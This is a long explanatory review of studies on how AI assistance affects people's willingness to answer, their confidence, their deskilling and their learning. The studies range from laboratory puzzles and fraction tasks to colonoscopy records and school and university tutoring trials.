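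In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. Because the model sometimes failed to respond, a repeat of the experiment used wrong answers it had produced earlier, and the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The result hardly changed when the advice appeared on screen unrequested, with figures of 35 per cent without advice and 1 per cent with it.

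One experiment paid people 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither paid nor deducted anything for "I don't know". People without AI declined to answer 21 per cent of the time and were right 33 per cent of the time, while people with AI declined 2 per cent of the time and were right 17 per cent. At these rates, a person would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it. The payments made people consult the AI slightly less and answer more accurately. The next experiment reminded participants of the payments before every question. People with AI then declined 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when there were no payments, but people without AI declined 41 per cent of the time.

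Across the experiments that measured correct answers, AI reduced their share from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent when there were no payments. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show what would happen with an AI that was usually right. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly, though all those tested failed on the hardest one. With a reliable AI, people should say "I don't know" less often, because they would have a good way of finding out. By Kubsch's standard, a participant who had found AI dependable on films might even have been justified in believing it here. Unlike the puzzle answers, film details are nearly impossible to check by thinking, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere.

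### Confidence without accuracy

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people with the chatbot were on average 77.0 per cent confident in their answers, compared with 65.3 per cent for those without it. Some extra confidence was reasonable, because access to the chatbot also raised average accuracy from about 46 to 51 per cent. But confidence rose by more, so overconfidence grew from about 20 points to 26. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more faulty answers.

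The gap was far larger in the film experiments. Without AI or payments, people reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right 28 per cent of the time. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they were right 10 per cent of the time. People without AI declined to answer more often, presumably with low confidence, but this explains little of the difference. Even if everyone who declined had reported zero, average confidence among the rest would have been only about 36.

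People's confidence in an answer is useful mainly as a warning to think again. In Shaw and Nave's third study, where people rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. A rating ten points higher did go with 22 per cent higher odds of being correct, but having the chatbot's answer seems to have reassured people whether or not it was correct.

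### What people report about their own work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs, who described 936 tasks for which they had used AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Workers also said their thinking had shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's output into their work and overseeing the task. They gave time pressure, the limits of their job and unfamiliar subjects as reasons for not thinking more critically.

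The survey is good evidence about where people use AI, what they notice themselves doing and why they think they do it, but it does not establish that AI made anyone think less. People may trust AI more on easy or routine tasks, which need less thought anyway. Respondents also reported how much effort they spent, and people can spend less effort without thinking badly.

Lee and colleagues asked about the "enaction" of critical thinking, meaning actions that are signs of it, and not about the thinking itself. They first gave participants examples, such as checking the accuracy of code, which helped people recognise critical thinking but may also have prompted them to remember more of it. Self-report is weakest for surrender, because a worker who never thought of checking an answer won't remember failing to check it, as Kubsch points out about questionnaires of this kind.

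Records of behaviour avoid this problem, but they don't show whether an answer needed checking. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to verify them. Many of those people may have wanted only a minor fact, such as a film's running time, that was not worth checking.

### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

One objection to the experiments is that researchers chose puzzles that fool people and then made the AI give the wrong answer half the time, or nearly always. Current models can solve the bat-and-ball problem. A participant who trusted the chatbot because chatbots had usually been right in ordinary life had good evidence for doing so, but the experimenters had secretly made this one unreliable.

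The experiments measure how people respond to an AI's errors, so estimating everyday harm from them also requires knowing how often the AI is wrong. If people accept 80 per cent of its wrong answers, they end up with 40 wrong answers in 100 when it is wrong half the time, but only 4 when it is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

People follow an AI's errors even when researchers haven't planted them. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's own suggestions on questions where the model was uncertain. Participants adopted 77.0 per cent of the correct suggestions and 61.0 per cent of the wrong ones. This 16-point gap is close to the 13 points in Shaw and Nave's first study, although Xu and colleagues used quite different questions, selected for being difficult for the model.

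As of December 2026, Shaw and Nave's experiments do not seem to have been directly replicated, apart from the small online repeat within the original project. The closest independent test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In four preregistered experiments, people answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was more adversarial than an ordinary chatbot, though participants were warned that it might be wrong and told to think critically.

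The most demanding experiment had 420 students. After four discussions, the AI argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident in. Among students who received no feedback, it persuaded 48 per cent of those it had misled in all four earlier discussions and 38 per cent of those it had advised correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among students who learned the correct answer after each discussion, an AI with a bad record persuaded only 21 per cent. The students were not paid for accuracy, so feedback can help even without the payments that accompanied it in Shaw and Nave's study.

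But feedback also taught students to trust an AI with a good record, and that AI then persuaded 67 per cent of them to give up a right answer. The arguments also mattered, since across all conditions conversations changed 42 per cent of answers, while a bare message stating the wrong answer changed 17 per cent. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a high need for cognition were harder to mislead.

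Jones and colleagues point out that people usually consult AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing its errors, and the feedback that helped these students is often missing. Someone who follows an AI's career advice may wait years to see the result, and even then won't know how the alternative would have turned out.

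## What people can do after the AI is taken away

Copying a correct answer from an AI usually does a person no harm at the time, but they may later find that they can no longer work out such answers alone. The case for protecting reflection depends partly on how often this happens.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A translator with 20 years' experience who now only corrects machine drafts may slowly lose the ability to write a first version. A student who has used AI for every translation since the course began never developed that ability, which Ke and colleagues call "never-skilling" in a 2026 article on medical education. Researchers can show deskilling only by measuring the same people's unaided performance before and after they start using AI, while showing never-skilling requires comparing people who learned with AI to similar people who learned without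 it. The translator still knows what a good translation looks like and could probably recover the skill with practice, whereas the student might not notice that anything was missing.

### Why help might weaken ability

The simplest explanation is that people lose practice. They acquire skills by practising them and forget them more slowly if they keep using them. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that handing the practice to an AI will almost certainly make a skill harder to acquire.

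Liu and colleagues, who ran the fraction experiments described earlier, propose two more mechanisms. The first is that AI may change people's sense of how long work should take. Someone used to getting answers in a few seconds may find ten minutes of work unreasonable, even if it seemed normal a year earlier. This effect would reinforce itself, because each use of AI would make unaided work feel harder and the next use more tempting. The second is that people may become worse at judging their own ability. They learn what they can do by struggling with problems, so someone who never struggles may give up on a problem they could have solved.

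The explanations lead to different predictions. If people have lost practice, they should make more mistakes even when they try hard. If their sense of a reasonable effort has shifted, they should give up sooner, and paying them to persist should restore much of their performance. If they know their own ability less well, their expected scores should be further from their actual scores. Liu and colleagues recorded whether people made mistakes or gave up, but not what scores they expected, so their experiments cannot distinguish between the last two explanations.

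### Fractions and reading without GPT-5

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments. In Experiment 1, people worked through 12 fraction problems that started with 3/5 + 1/4 and got harder. A random subset had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The instructions had mentioned only that it would be missing for some problems. Experiment 2 repeated this with some improvements. Experiment 3 used reading questions like those in American college entrance tests, five with GPT-5 available and three without.

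| Final problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (fractions), after using AI | 185 | 57% | 20% |
| Experiment 1, never had AI | 120 | 74% | 11% |
| Experiment 2 (fractions), after using AI | 308 | 71% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Experiment 3 (reading), after using AI | 85 | 76% | 8% |
| Experiment 3, never had AI | 83 | 89% | 1% |

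The 17-point difference in Experiment 1 is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people with GPT-5 could reach three by copying its answers. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the worst case, where none of the excluded people would have solved any of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 per cent.

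Experiment 2 dealt with this by first testing everyone on three easy fractions and excluding some people based on their results. The two groups lost similar shares, about 12 and 13 per cent. The people without AI also got a sidebar of worked examples that vanished when GPT-5 did, in case the sudden change on the screen had put people off. The difference shrank to 6 points but was still statistically significant, and it was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy fractions. People who had used GPT-5 also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (*P* = 0.24). In the reading experiment, both differences were significant.

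A skipped problem counted as unsolved. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the difference in each experiment (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6 and 7 of 13). The rest came from wrong answers, so giving up explains only part of the difference.

Liu and colleagues conclude that AI impaired people's performance, which suggests that it made them worse at fractions. Much of the difference could instead be improvement that the AI users missed, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The people without AI had just practised fractions for about ten minutes, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the final problems was identical to a practice problem. The reading questions also all had the same form, asking how one author would respond to another. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something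 unrelated would help to show whether the AI users had lost anything.

In Experiment 2, 61 per cent of people with GPT-5 said they had used it mainly to get answers, and 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or clarification. Those who asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like people who never had AI.

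People chose for themselves how to use GPT-5, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. A further 37 people reported not using it, and most of them had never sent it a message. They solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the group without AI, although both groups had practised unaided. These 37 people were presumably better at fractions, or more determined, from the start. The groups' scores on the three easy fractions were similar, but such a short test would miss many differences in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the related point that researchers in trials of this kind randomise the tool people get, but at best partly observe how much of the thinking people then do themselves.

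Participants also had little reason to persist. Everyone received the same payment however many problems they solved, and the instructions promised no penalty for wrong answers. An accountant whose AI fails on the day a tax return is due has much more reason to keep trying. Participants faced the final problems immediately after losing access to GPT-5, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next morning. *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, described the effect as a decline "in the long run", which the experiments did not measure.

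### Learning something new with AI

Most adults met fractions at school, so the experiments on fractions are weak evidence about someone who has AI from the first lesson. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this more directly in a trial for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), they randomly assigned 52 software developers to complete a learning task with or without AI, then tested them all without it. Those who used AI scored 17 per cent lower on average and did not finish the task significantly faster.

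The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user below about 77 per cent of the people who learned without AI. But the study had only 52 developers, so the true difference could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations. The developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, though like the people who asked GPT-5 for answers, they may have been less able or less interested to begin with.

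Larger trials have found similar results, including one in Turkish schools in which GPT-4 improved pupils' practice but lowered their later exam scores. The pattern applies to knowledge as well as skills. Cash and colleagues describe a study in which people learned about a topic from either Google or an AI, then advised a friend about it without any help. The AI users spent less time learning, learned less, and gave shorter advice that raters found less helpful. The Google users had to open links and combine what they found, which the AI did for the other group.

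### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

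The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the second figure comes from doctors who were still using it regularly. On days with AI in the same three months, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was lower than their rate before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Since the AI is supposed to raise detection, either the doctors had become considerably worse or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

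The patients had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the records lacked a reason for more than a third of the examinations, so they could not fully compare the two groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

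If AI did cause the decline, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and they still did 648 examinations without AI, not many fewer than the 795 in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. Such a change in attention might pass within days if the AI were permanently removed.

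In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that is easier to record than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory analysis.

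| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group, and they suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish study and Pedersen's. Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline over three years in which doctors had AI for other examinations.

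These results are reassuring, but they do not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the results are still statistically compatible with a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last period, long enough to have improved with or without AI. A loss of skill caused by AI could have cancelled out some of that improvement, but the study had no group that never used AI, so this can't be checked.

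None of these doctors learned colonoscopy with AI from the beginning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who did so with conventionally trained doctors and reported that AI in training improved later performance. This is weak evidence against never-skilling, because the study used past records of only six doctors.

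### Essays and brain recordings

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab drew wide attention in 2025 with *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions. Eighteen people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. While the participants wrote, the researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) to estimate how strongly different brain regions were working together. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them.

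Eighteen people returned for a fourth session. Those from the ChatGPT group now wrote alone, while those who had written alone used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the first group's weaker connections and recall did not fully return to normal, and called this lasting effect "cognitive debt". The first group's results are the study's only evidence on what people can do after AI is taken away, and they come from fewer than 18 people.

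Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found that the original study's results section gives the people who switched away from ChatGPT the better score for quoting in the fourth session, while its discussion says the opposite. Its researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, which raises the expected number of false positives, and didn't clearly explain how they chose the pairs or corrected for so many tests.

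Even if weaker connections were soundly measured, they would be hard to interpret, because, as Stanković and colleagues point out, they could reflect a change of strategy, a shift in attention or lower motivation. People who let ChatGPT write an essay naturally use their brains differently while doing so, and remember less of a text they did not compose. That doesn't show that they would write a worse essay alone the following month. The search engine group also used an outside tool, yet could quote their essays about as well as the people who had no help, so using a tool doesn't always impair recall.

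### What a survey of 299 students can support

In early 2026, two news outlets reported that AI was eroding students' thinking, both describing a single survey that took students seven to ten minutes. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mindblowing* (2026) said that one unit of additional AI use "results in a 66% decline in reflection" and a 41 per cent drop in critical thinking. SAN's headline, *America's STEM students are falling into an 'AI dependence spiral'*, presented the spiral as already under way.

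Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, asked STEM students at five North American universities how much they used and trusted AI and how they approached their coursework. Across the 299 responses analysed, students who used AI more reported less reflection (an association of −0.66), less need to understand the material (−0.21) and less critical thinking (−0.41).

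These numbers are in standard deviations, not percentages. The first means that a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection. If students averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, that would be about half a point, or 15 per cent, below the average.

The survey also cannot show that AI use caused the difference. Students who dislike reflecting on coursework may use AI more, and a student with two jobs and a dull course might both reflect less and use AI more. Choudhuri and colleagues used a statistical model in which trust affects AI use and AI use affects habits of thought, but they chose those directions from theory before fitting the model. In the simplest such model, with one cause and one effect, the estimated strength of the relationship is the same whichever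 variable is treated as the cause. A large sample makes that estimate more precise but does not show which variable is the cause.

A "spiral" is also a change over time, and each student took the survey only once. Students described their own habits and were never tested on what they could do, with or without AI. Choudhuri and colleagues state in their limitations that they report associations, not causation. The outlets might have been more careful if the paper had kept to this, but its subtitle refers to AI's "impacts", and its abstract proposes a "cognitive debt cycle" in which AI use weakens students' habits.

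The survey is still useful for choosing what to test next. It found that students who were confident with computers and enjoyed technology tended to use AI more, and that experience with AI did not seem to protect anyone. A trial could check whether these students also lose more when they no longer have the AI.

### Ranking the studies

Random assignment matters most in this ranking because it is the best protection against differences between people who choose AI and people who do not. The next most important criteria are the number of participants and whether researchers tested what they could do without AI. The studies rank roughly in this order, strongest first.

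| Study | Comparison | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Experiments 2 and 3 | Random assignment, 753 people analysed | Lower unaided performance minutes after using AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | Random assignment, 52 people | Less learning of new material, by an uncertain amount |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Random assignment, then uneven exclusions | Little without the two later experiments |
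| Pedersen and colleagues | The same 13 doctors before, during and after AI | No large, lasting loss in this group |
| Budzyń and colleagues | The same 19 doctors before and during AI, from past records | A possible decline on days without AI |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Three groups of 18, with 18 people switching later | Ideas for larger experiments |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | One survey, with no test of ability | An association between AI use and reported habits |

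The studies would rank differently for a reader interested in working life. The strongest experiments lasted about 15 minutes and used problems that few adults need to solve, whereas the colonoscopy studies followed professionals for months in work where a missed growth could be fatal.

### Over months and years

Evidence about longer periods comes mostly from education. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had unrestricted access to ChatGPT while studying did substantially worse on a test several weeks later. So the harm to learning can outlast the study session, at least for material that students never learned properly.

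*PAUSE* (September 2026) describes a much larger analysis, of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could readily answer. They also did worse on later supervised questions about this material, and the decline lasted. Lost practice would produce this pattern, and the data come from ordinary study rather than a laboratory. But no one assigned these students to use AI, and other things about schools and students changed over those ten years. The finding would be more convincing if performance held up on problems that AI could not easily answer.

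A decade of data on tutoring cannot show how ten years of daily AI use affects adults who already have a skill, because nobody has yet used a capable language model for that long.

### Attention and working memory

People often worry that AI will make them less intelligent in general, not just worse at particular skills. Cash and colleagues, psychologists at three North American universities, argue that a general decline is less likely than the loss of particular skills. They distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft, from basic cognitive abilities, such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). They expect people to lose skills they hand over completely, but think basic abilities "might prove more resilient".

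Their main evidence is research on cognitive training. People who practise memory or attention tasks get better at those tasks, but rarely at others. If months of deliberate practice hardly change working memory, a few months without practice may not change it much either. A person who uses AI for letters and spreadsheets also still uses attention and working memory to drive, cook and follow conversations.

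The argument, which Cash and colleagues make in a three-page article, is plausible but indirect, because the training research did not study AI. An ability can be hard to raise above its normal level but easy to let fall below it, as fitness is for an athlete near their limit. Cash and colleagues also note one exception: schooling appears to produce modest changes in basic abilities. If schoolwork can raise these abilities, having AI do it for years might leave them lower than they would have been. Cash and colleagues regard this as an open question, especially for young children.

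Reflective capacity doesn't fall entirely on either side of their distinction, because it needs both working memory and the readiness to think that Stanovich described. Someone could lose that readiness while their working memory stayed intact. Cash and colleagues list AI's effects on people's disposition to think, and on their knowledge of their own thinking, as open questions. The closest evidence so far is the number of problems people skipped after they lost access to GPT-5, which rose clearly in the reading experiment but only slightly in the better of the two fractions experiments.

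## AI help that builds ability

The people who asked GPT-5 for hints in the fractions experiment later did well without it, but they had chosen to use it that way. In several large trials, mostly in schools and universities, researchers instead randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI help. The results range from clear harm to gains as large as those from a human tutor.

### How much help is too much

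Scaffolding is help that lets a learner do something they cannot yet do alone, and that the helper withdraws as the learner improves. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. For example, a parent might hold the saddle while a child learns to cycle, then let go as the child learns to balance. If the parent is still holding it a year later, the help keeps the bicycle upright but no longer builds the child's ability.

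Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop tutoring software, described the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. Learners who get too much help skip the thinking that would have taught them something, while those who get too little get stuck, practise their mistakes or give up. The right amount also changes as they learn. Beginners in algebra often learn more from reading worked solutions than from attempting the problems, but this advantage shrinks with experience and can reverse. An AI that gives a full solution is therefore not always harmful.

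Learners are poor judges of the right amount of help, because practice that feels easy may teach little. The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve later performance. These difficulties are desirable only if the learner can overcome them. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. The rereaders recalled more after five minutes (81 per cent against 75) but less after a week (42 per cent against 56).

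Manu Kapur's "productive failure" applies a similar idea to teaching. Pupils might try to invent a measure of how consistently a footballer scores before anyone teaches them the standard deviation. Most fail, and the teacher then explains the method using their attempts. Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies in 2021 and found that pupils who tried problems first did better than those taught first, by 0.36 standard deviations. Some of that advantage may depend on how the other pupils were taught, because *DIY productive failure*, a study of a large undergraduate biology course, found that very few earlier studies had compared productive failure with active learning, in which students alternate between practice and short explanations.

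### A maths trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI help for learners. The trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems on it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

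The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT-4 in a plain chat window, instructed to help them solve the problem. The rest had the same model with much longer instructions to give hints and never the full solution. These instructions included the correct solution, common mistakes and the teachers' advice on handling them.

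| Average score out of 100 | Practice, with help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor with teachers' hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The figures for the two AI groups add the estimated effect of the AI to the textbook group's average.)

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against reading the tutor's result as a gain in learning. The tutor's safeguards only prevented the drop in exam scores seen with the plain chatbot.

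Pupils who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* attributes the loss to pupils using the chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent GPT-4 that message ten times for each of 57 problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its logical errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam questions, so Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils were copying answers without taking in the reasoning.

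This part of the evidence is weaker than the main result. For problems that the chatbot always got right, the same analysis estimates a loss of 3.5 points on the matching exam question, with a standard error of 2.7, so the loss could easily be chance. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, so they might do less harm, or pupils might copy from them even more readily. Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences.

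In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. The study also took place in one school when chatbots were new, and students took the exam minutes after practicing.

### One question, answered two ways

In one of the practice problems, students had to find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. Suppose that Elif, an eleventh-grader, asks the plain chatbot for the answer. It finds the slope of the original line, uses the same slope for the new one, substitutes the point and gets 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0. Elif copies this equation after a single exchange, having made no decision except to trust the chatbot.

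She begins by making the same request to the tutor. It asks what she has tried so far and offers no mathematics. She admits that she hasn't started, so it asks what she knows about the slopes of parallel lines.

Elif says they are equal, so the slope here must be 2. Her teachers expected this mistake. Following their notes, the tutor points out that the equation isn't yet in the form *y* = *mx* + *c*. Elif rearranges it to *y* = (2/3)*x* + 5/3 and corrects the slope to 2/3.

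Then she gets stuck again, and the tutor asks what she needs in order to write the equation of a line. She answers that she needs a slope and a point, and realises that she has both. She writes *y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2), which simplifies to 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0. The tutor confirms the answer and asks her to explain how she got it.

Elif has done all the algebra and corrected her own error. But the tutor chose each next step for her by bringing up slopes, catching the mistake and asking what a line needs. Nobody will do that for her in the exam. This may be why pupils with the tutor did so well during practice but no better than the textbook group afterwards.

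A tutor that scaffolded fully would later withdraw these prompts. On the next problem of this type, it might wait for a complete attempt before commenting, and on the one after that, it might say only whether her answer was right. In the instructions they published for this problem, Bastani and colleagues told the tutor to start with as little information as possible and add more if the pupil struggled, but they did not tell it to help less as the pupil improved from one problem to the next.

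### Trials in which people learned more

Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard tested an AI tutor on 194 physics students, who each studied one topic with the tutor and another in class. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported average scores of 4.4 after the tutor and 3.6 after the class. The class was a strong comparison because Kestin already taught by active learning. According to KQED, he gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class and told it to encourage students to try a problem before revealing the answer. Students took the tests right after each lesson, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

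The largest trial so far covers whole university courses. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design their own AI tools and randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. The trial included 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Compared with earlier years, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in classes with the tools than in the others, though the true figure could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.59.

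Instructors produced a wide range of tools, including practice tutors, simulated companies for students to question, and coaches that asked questions instead of answering them. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. The trial was too small to show which designs worked. Instructors who build a tool for their own students may also teach more carefully that term.

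Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from ordinary ChatGPT without safeguards. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, a difference that could more easily be chance (*P* = 0.068). Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Excluding those who admitted doing so cuts the gain by almost half. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

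How students used ChatGPT seemed to matter. Those who had it write for them got much higher marks on the first essay, but when they wrote alone a week later, they did no better than students who had never had AI. The evidence is weak because this group probably had only about seven students, and they had chosen to work that way.

In the other trials, the size of the benefit depended partly on what the comparison group was doing:

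| Trial | AI help | Comparison group | When tested alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain GPT-4 | Textbook and notes | Same session | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Tutor with teachers' hints | Textbook and notes | Same session | −0.01 SD |
| Kestin and colleagues | Tutor built for the course | Active-learning class | Straight after | 4.4 against 3.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by instructors | Classes without the tools | Course exams | +0.32 SD |
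| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary ChatGPT | Reading and web search | Same session | +0.28 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary ChatGPT | Reading and web search | One week later | +0.21 SD |
| *StudentBench* | One hour with a general model | Unrelated videos | Straight after | +0.38 SD |
| *Making AI Tutoring Productive* | AI added to practice software | Same software without AI | One week later | Marginal, in one version |

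*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Handshake AI, tested tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. One hour with an AI tutor raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than watching unrelated videos did, or one or two more correct answers out of 27. The table gives this result in standard deviations of people's gains, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Expert human tutors did about as well as the AI. That comparison is more informative than the one with videos, because almost any hour of study should raise scores more than watching unrelated videos.

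*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) makes a much harder comparison, because pupils with and without AI support used the same research-based practice software. Among more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, those with AI recovered from their mistakes in fewer attempts but worked through fewer questions. A week later, they showed only marginal gains, mostly on material they had practised, and only where the software also required them to master each exercise before moving on.

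The comparison group does not fully explain the difference between the two tutors' results, since students using the Harvard tutor did better than those in a good class, while students using the Turkish one only did as well as those with a textbook. A plain chatbot does not always do harm, either. Contractor and Reyes's students had to learn new material, and more than half of those given AI asked it to explain concepts. The Turkish pupils had to hand in problems for a grade, which made copying tempting. Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, so the Turkish result for the plain chatbot is not typical of AI help.

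People with less experience sometimes gain more. In a trial in Taipei, all the pupils learning to program had the same AI tutor, but for some of them software also chose each next problem to suit their progress. According to The Hechinger Report, this helped beginners more than pupils who already knew some of the language. AI can also help teachers. In a trial with 1,000 elementary school pupils, described in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, human tutors received suggestions from an AI. Pupils became 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to 9 points more likely if their tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings. The suggestions led tutors to ask pupils more often to explain their thinking.

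### What Go and chess players learned from programs

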